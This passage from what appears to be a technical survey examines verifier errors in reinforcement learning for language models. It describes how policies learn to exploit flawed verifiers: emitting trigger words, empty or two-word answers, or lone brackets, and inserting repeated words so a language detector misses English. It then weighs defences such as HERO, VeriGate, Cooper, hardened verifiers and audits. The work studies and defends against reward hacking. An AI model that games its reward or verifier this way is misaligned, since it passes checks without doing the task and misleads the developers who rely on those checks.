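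The trigger also has to earn more reward than solving the problem. When "python" earned a reward half the time, the policy learned almost as well as with an exact verifier, probably because it soon solved more than half of the sums. When the trigger earned a reward 80% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps.

A flaw in a verifier affects training only if the policy produces the text that triggers it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word had no effect. The same verifier can be harmless for one policy and disastrous for another, and an error rate measured on a third model's responses won't show which case applies.

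### How policies avoid false negatives

When the verifier rejected responses containing `\[`, a LaTeX command that starts a displayed formula, the policies learned to stop using it, and their final accuracy was almost the same as with an exact verifier. When the verifier instead rejected responses that left the command out, OLMo3-7B lost nearly nine points, so policies cannot always avoid false negatives without losing accuracy.

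In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost no correct response earned a reward at first. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then learned to do the arithmetic. OLMo3-7B kept answering in English but inserted repeated words that kept the language-detection program from identifying the text as English. These are undesirable side effects, but both models still learned arithmetic because only correct answers could earn a reward.

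False negatives are more harmful if the policy cannot avoid them. In the problem with an angle of 45°, a policy could learn to write π/4 instead. If the reference answer is a full sentence or an unusual matrix expression, a consistent change of style may not be enough to match it. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects all answers from some domain, the policy has nothing to learn from in that domain. This is close to what happened to the policy trained on the Principia Collection with Math-Verify.

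Which error does more harm therefore depends on whether the policy can change how often it occurs. A false positive that the policy can trigger is the most dangerous, because training makes it more frequent. False negatives that depend on style tend to become less frequent, and those that depend on the reference answer mainly remove the affected problems from training. These experiments used invented flaws in a simple task, but the pattern was the same with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter policy.

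### When reward rises as correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical account of how false positives accumulate. They divide responses into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and rejected ones. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. If p is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then

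share of correct responses = p(1 − q)

The policy's reward depends only on p. Suppose the verifier accepts half of the responses and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 70%, but 40% of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.70, while the share of correct responses has fallen to 42%. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

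The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall.

Moya and colleagues also derive a condition for q to grow. For each group of responses, they take the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make that group more likely. They call these directions s_C for correct responses, s_W for accepted wrong ones and s_R for rejected ones. The share of wrong answers among accepted responses grows if

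(s_W − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q‖s_W − s_C‖² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong responses over correct ones. For instance, a policy might learn to state its answer confidently in a box, which could make correct answers more likely to pass. If confident wrong answers also pass and are easier to produce, they may increase even faster. The term can also be negative, in which case learning to solve problems works against the false positives.

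The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. Accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. This is a mathematical form of the feedback in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. It describes smooth updates on the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it does not predict when a particular GRPO run will fail.

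### Why the training record cannot reveal false positives

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, detect the problem from the training data alone, even with a record of every problem, response, verdict and change to the policy.

Their argument compares two cases in which the verifier gives exactly the same verdicts. Every response it accepts is correct in the first case, while some are wrong in the second. The policy learns only from the verdicts, so training is the same in both cases and produces the same record. Any program that sees only this record must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both. Even if we knew that some accepted answers were wrong, the record would not show which ones, because different sets of wrong answers could produce identical records.

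The same reasoning limits what a developer can do about false positives. Suppose a change to training reduces accepted wrong answers without reducing correct ones. If the wrong answers were the correct ones and vice versa, the record would be the same, but the change would reduce correct answers. So no method that relies on the record alone can guarantee a good result in both cases.

In practice, a developer may still notice that something is wrong. When Zhao and colleagues' policy began to answer nearly every question with a two-word heading, anyone reading its responses could have seen the failure, but only by knowing, independently of the verifier, that a heading is not an answer. The proof rules out guaranteed detection but still allows for useful clues. It matters more in practice for plausible mistakes, such as a count that is off by one but within the checker's tolerance, because a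 rise in such answers would look like progress. Detecting them requires outside information about correctness, such as an oracle reward or audits of sampled responses.

### Gains from random rewards

A benchmark gain is not always evidence that the policy learned from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received random rewards. Correct and wrong answers were equally likely to earn a reward, so J was 0 and the theory predicts no improvement. But accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

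Researchers disagree about the cause. One group attributes the gains to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen a policy's existing habits even when rewards contain no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a code-like style, which works well for it on these problems, and random rewards made this style more common.

Another group suspects contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.60% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.80%. Training with random rewards might have helped the Qwen model recall memorized answers. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

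A third explanation is that the strength of the model matters more than its family. Supporters of this explanation calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and they report gains from random rewards in models other than Qwen. The experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

Comparisons between verifiers are still informative despite this dispute, because each compares runs that start from the same policy. If random rewards help one run, they would probably help the other too. But the benefit may differ, because verifiers differ in how many responses they accept and in which formats they accept most often. A verifier could therefore raise scores by a point or two by rewarding a style that already suits the policy, even if its verdicts are no more accurate. TinyV's average gain of 1.6 points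 on three ordinary tests, including MATH-500, came from this same Qwen2.5-Math-7B model.

Training with random rewards would show how much of an improvement occurs without information from the verifier. Tests written after the model's release would reduce the risk that it had memorized the answers, and policies from other model families would show whether a result depends on Qwen. Such policies are rare in this literature. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the same LLM verifier improved all three Qwen-based policies but reduced the Llama policy's accuracy by almost a third.

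## Can a learned verifier be added without inviting exploitation?

Developers can limit the risk of exploitation, but no published method removes it. Researchers have tried limiting how much reward a learned verifier can give, training it against known tricks, and checking its verdicts against a more trusted judge.

### If either verifier can accept

A hybrid verifier rewards an answer if either of its parts accepts it. Suppose the rule-based checker rejects 12% of correct answers, as Math-Verify did on Skywork-OR1, and the learned verifier accepts 60% of those. The hybrid then misses

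12% × (1 − 0.60) = 4.8%

of correct answers. Wrong answers also get a second chance. If the checker accepts none of them and the learned verifier accepts 2%, the hybrid accepts 2%. Judged by J, which is one minus the two error rates, the hybrid is still an improvement, at about 0.93 compared with 0.88 for the checker alone.

The danger does not show up in these averages. Suppose the learned verifier accepts an opening bracket as the answer to any problem. The checker correctly rejects the bracket every time, but rejected answers go to the learned verifier, so the bracket always earns a reward. The checker's high precision does not prevent this, because precision measures only how many of the answers it accepts are correct. This is why Huang and colleagues' policy could exploit their fine-tuned verifier even though Math-Verify ran first.

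A developer could instead require both verifiers to accept an answer. The bracket would then receive no reward, but neither would a correct answer in notation that the checker cannot interpret. If the learned verifier also rejected 3% of the correct answers that the checker accepts, the share of correct answers missed would rise from 12% to about 14.6%. Requiring both to accept could help if the checker's tolerance is too loose, but it cannot recover correct answers that the checker rejects.

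### Limiting the score to a narrow range

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduced HERO, a method that lets a reward model adjust the checker's verdict slightly but not overturn it. The checker first divides the responses to a problem into accepted and rejected ones. A reward model then scores all of them, and HERO rescales the scores separately for the accepted and the rejected responses. If u is a response's position among those with the same verdict, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, its reward is

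−α + 2αu if the checker rejected it,

1 − β + 2βu if the checker accepted it.

When α and β are both 0.05, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers and to 0.1 for the others.

HERO needs to limit the influence of its reward model, AceMath-7B-RM. On 750 responses to HardVerify-Math problems, the model accepted 46.4% of wrong answers at the most lenient threshold tested. A hybrid using that threshold would give each of those answers the full reward. HERO can raise a wrong answer's reward by at most 0.1, which leaves it far below the reward for any answer the checker accepted.

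The limit also applies to correct answers that the checker rejects. Suppose two of the eight responses in a group are correct, but the checker rejects one of them along with the six incorrect ones. With ordinary rewards of 1 and 0, the rejected correct response gets an advantage of −0.38. With HERO, it gets −0.22 if the reward model ranks it first among the seven rejected responses and their scores are evenly spaced. Training still pushes the policy away from this correct response, but less strongly.

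HERO has a much larger effect when the checker rejects all eight responses. Ordinary rewards would give no signal, but HERO's rewards differ slightly, and standard GRPO scales up these differences by dividing them by their small standard deviation. With evenly spaced scores, the top response gets an advantage of +1.53 whether α is 0.05 or 0.5. This helps if the response is a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejected, but if it is text that exploits a flaw in the reward model, the policy learns to write more of it. The narrow range therefore protects the policy only when a group contains at least one accepted answer.

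Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct solutions, then trained it on sets of 2,000 problems. They chose one set from problems on which a generated answer had passed the checker, and another from problems on which it had failed. A failed answer could be wrong or just hard to check, so the second set probably includes both kinds. The table gives average accuracy on four ordinary math tests and on two tests whose answers are hard to check by rules.

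| Training problems | Reward | Ordinary tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the checker | Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Passed the checker | Rule-based checker alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Passed the checker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as verifier | 58.1% | 62.5% |
| Passed the checker | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Failed the checker | Reward model alone | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Failed the checker | Rule-based checker alone | 47.4% | 54.2% |
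| Failed the checker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as verifier | 55.6% | 54.5% |
| Failed the checker | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO gave the best average in every case, and again with a second policy, OctoThinker-8B. After training on a mixture of the two sets, its lead over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was much smaller, at 0.8 points on both kinds of test. Tao and colleagues did not compare HERO with a hybrid that runs the checker first.

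Another HERO result suggests how much these scores may vary by chance. HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores for that problem vary more. With this weight, accuracy on HardVerify-Math rose from 69.4% to 73.2%, or by about ten of its 250 problems. But standard GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group, which cancels any factor that multiplies all of them. Unless the training code applied the weight after normalization, the improvement must have come from something else, and chance is the obvious explanation.

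The separation between accepted and rejected responses seems to matter. When Tao and colleagues simply added the two rewards with different weights, accuracy on HardVerify-Math stayed between 60.2% and 61.4%. The reward model's average score can exceed 30 during training, so unless a developer rescales it, it can outweigh the checker even at a weight of 0.1.

Training collapsed when the reward model was used alone on problems that had failed the checker. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, while the reward kept rising. HERO relies most on the reward model for problems like these, because the checker often rejects every response. Its final scores show no collapse, but the published curves comparing it with the checker come from training on the easily checked problems, where the risk of collapse is lowest.

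### Consulting a reward model only when every response fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts when a learned model can influence training. If Math-Verify accepts some responses to a problem and rejects others, the method uses ordinary GRPO. If Math-Verify rejects all of them, a process reward model scores each step. If Math-Verify accepts all of them, the process reward model is not used, whereas HERO would still rank the responses.

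VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, so an early step gets credit if it leads to good later ones. For example, steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 get totals of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. The method then subtracts the group's average total from each step's total, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that step.

The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, averaged over six math benchmarks.

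| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Math-Verify, standard GRPO | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| One process reward score per response, always | 10.0% |
| One process reward score per response, only when all fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step scores, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step scores, only when all fail | 27.8% |

Restricting the process reward model to failed groups prevented most of the damage, however the researchers used its scores. The improvement over ordinary training was smaller. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for this policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, which are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 points, respectively. About 70% of the smaller policy's gain came from AMC, and Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of the gain without a process reward model.

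The researchers prove that adding the same amount to every total in a group, or multiplying every total by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. A habit that raises all the totals equally therefore doesn't increase any response's advantage. However, the proof does not cover exploits that appear in only some of the responses, as they normally do at first. It also does not cover a trick that raises every step's score equally, because this raises the totals of longer solutions more. The first step of a solution with six mediocre steps scored at 0.5 each has a total of 3.0, compared with 2.7 for a solution with three good steps scored at 0.9 each.

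The restriction is also weaker on hard problems. Before training, every response from the smaller policy failed on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. The process reward model would therefore control about four-fifths of the groups in DAPO-MATH, where Agrawal and colleagues also found its scores least reliable.

To test for exploitation, a second process reward model, not used in training, scored the policies' responses. The policy trained on process rewards alone averaged 0.51 with the training reward model and 0.03 with the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it had learned fewer ways to exploit one particular model. But both policies gave correct final answers less than 2% of the time in this evaluation, so VeriGate's better result did not come with more solved problems.

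### Training a verifier to reject known tricks

After finding that judges accepted empty responses, Zhao and colleagues trained verifiers to reject them. They started with the 160,000 examples used to train the verifier from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. For 20,000 of these, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled the result as wrong. These sentences typically describe a plan, such as finding two sets and then their intersection, without carrying it out. They then fine-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined 180,000 examples.

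The new training data excluded the ten responses used in the earlier tests. The 7-billion-parameter verifier still rejected almost all of them, so it had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. On NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, it still accepted a colon as a correct answer 2.9% of the time, and the larger verifier accepted a comma 5.1% of the time. The smaller verifier's agreement with human annotators was high (a kappa of 0.90), so the extra training did not make it reject ordinary correct answers too readily.

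Zhao and colleagues tested these verifiers only on fixed responses, not as rewards for a policy. The added examples also all resemble the start of a solution, and the researchers suggest that phrases from the end, such as a claim to have checked the work, deserve similar study. Gupta and Joshi describe one study that did test hardening during training. Fine-tuning the judge on known triggers prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found other triggers that hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

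### Updating the verifier during training

If a policy keeps finding new ways to exploit the verifier, a developer can keep retraining the verifier, which DeepSeek wanted to avoid. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrains it at every training step. The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters, sees the reference answer, and gives a score between 0 and 1 with no written reasoning.

Cooper updates the verifier after each policy update. For each problem, it picks a response that a rule-based checker accepted, since such responses are nearly always correct. Another model rewrites this response to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer does not match the reference answer. The verifier then learns to score the original above the rewritten version. The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

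| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| The learned verifier, never updated | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Both policies ended far below their starting accuracy with the frozen verifier. In the Qwen run, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 at about step 120 as accuracy fell. The paper reports an average of 38.91% for the Qwen policy with this verifier, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.

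This failure weakens the case for discriminative verifiers. Policies exploited the frozen verifier even though it wrote no reasoning and was 89.4% accurate on the math part of VerifyBench, compared with 84.4% for xVerify-8B. The frozen verifier was the only judge of every response, whereas Huang and colleagues used xVerify only after Math-Verify, so the two experiments do not show which verifier is safer in the same role.

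Updating the verifier prevented the collapse, but the gain over Math-Verify was only about half a point, so Cooper's main achievement was making a learned verifier roughly as good a reward as rules. It is unclear why the updates worked, because the wrong examples used to train the verifier are rewritten solutions, not the responses the policy used to exploit it. The method also needs at least one response that the checker accepts, so the updates would stop if the policy collapsed completely into empty answers.

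### Correcting for known error rates

If the verifier's errors were random, a developer who knew the error rates could keep the verifier and correct the training update. Subtracting the false-positive rate from every reward and dividing the result by J, which is 1 minus the false-positive and false-negative rates, makes the average reward 0 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones. For example, with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.5, so an accepted response gets 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4.

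Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. It requires both error rates, and dividing by a small J magnifies the randomness in the rewards. GRPO would also cancel the correction, because its advantages do not change when every reward shifts by the same amount or is scaled by the same factor. The correction therefore has to come after GRPO normalises the rewards.

Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. It weights responses so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with true rewards. For example, it can give an accepted response a weight of b and a rejected one a weight of −(1 − b). If b is 0.1, a correct answer gets +0.1 with 90% probability and −0.9 with 10% probability, for an average of zero. A wrong answer gets an average of −(0.9 − a), where a is the unknown false-positive rate. As long as a is below 0.9, its value affects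 how strongly training discourages wrong answers, but not the direction of the average update.

During training, Cai and colleagues have TinyV recheck a tenth of the checker's rejections and use the results to estimate b. Suppose the checker accepts 500 of 1,000 responses and the learned verifier overturns 5 of 50 sampled rejections. About 50 of the 500 rejections are then mistakes, so b is about 50/550, or 9%. If a developer uses the learned verifier only for this estimate, a wrong answer that it wrongly accepts distorts the estimate but doesn't earn a full reward. A verifier that accepts too many wrong answers would still make the estimate too high.

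Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in a simulation where false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated error rates from a set of labelled responses, applied a similar correction to reward models, and gained up to 6.7 points on math. Its correction exactly recovers the average update for Dr. GRPO. For standard GRPO, the correction is only approximate because the developer also has to estimate the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had.

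These methods do not address exploitation, because they assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. If a learned verifier always accepts an opening bracket, the forward weights in the example give the bracket +0.1 every time, which is more than a correct answer gets on average. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive. They also cite a study that used a model's own mistakes as reference answers, where the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

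### Checking against a trusted judge

Egashira and colleagues trained a policy on arithmetic while alternating between a flawed verifier and an exact one, to test how often the exact one was needed. For flaws that normally made accuracy level off, using the exact verifier at every tenth step was mostly enough to restore learning, although learning remained slower. For a flaw that caused a collapse, that schedule only slightly delayed it, and preventing it required using the exact verifier at every second step.

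With 256 responses per step, a 500-step run would need 12,800 exact verdicts on the first schedule and 64,000 on the second. Checking arithmetic exactly takes almost no computation, but getting 64,000 verdicts from people or a very large model could be expensive. A developer who can afford a trusted judge for half of training might prefer to use it throughout.

In most cases the policy also kept the habit that triggered the flaw and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so training steps that used it provided no learning signal, and nearly all further learning came from steps that used the exact verifier.

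Moya and colleagues use a trusted judge for individual responses instead of whole steps. The training record alone is not enough, so they audit some of the accepted responses to find out whether each is really correct. They use these labels to calculate a correction, which they add to the normal update. They prove that the correction makes accepted wrong answers less likely and correct answers more likely, as long as it is stronger than the verifier's pressure in the other direction. The guarantee covers only the policy's next small change, so the developer has to keep auditing.

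The researchers tested this correction on simple decision problems and on a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell. The correction reversed the decline even though they audited only some of the responses.

With a hybrid verifier, a developer can find errors much faster by auditing the answers that only the learned verifier accepted. In the earlier example based on Huang and colleagues' figures, Math-Verify accepted 688 of 1,000 responses, and the learned verifier accepted 50 more, 5 of them wrong. The error rate is 10% among those 50, compared with less than 1% among all 738 accepted responses. A sudden rise in the number of answers that only the learned verifier accepts could also mean that the policy has found a weakness.

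### The remedies compared

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Cost | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid verifier | False negatives | A second verdict on each rejection | Yes, but policies exploited one learned verifier |
| HERO | Lack of signal when all verdicts agree, including some false negatives | A reward model's score for every response | Yes, with two policies |
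| VeriGate | Lack of signal when every response fails | Step scores for failed groups | Yes, with two Qwen policies |
| Hardened verifier | Known kinds of false positive | Extra examples and fine-tuning before training | Not by Zhao and colleagues; another study did, and new triggers remained |
| Cooper | False positives that the policy learns to exploit | A verifier update at every step and a model to write wrong answers | Yes, with two small policies |
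| Gradient correction | Random errors | An estimate of one or both error rates | Yes, but not against exploitable errors |
| Alternation with an exact verifier | Exploitable false positives | Trusted verdicts at 10% to 50% of steps | Yes, on arithmetic |
| Audits | Accepted wrong answers | Trusted labels for some accepted responses | Yes, on simple decision problems and one language model |
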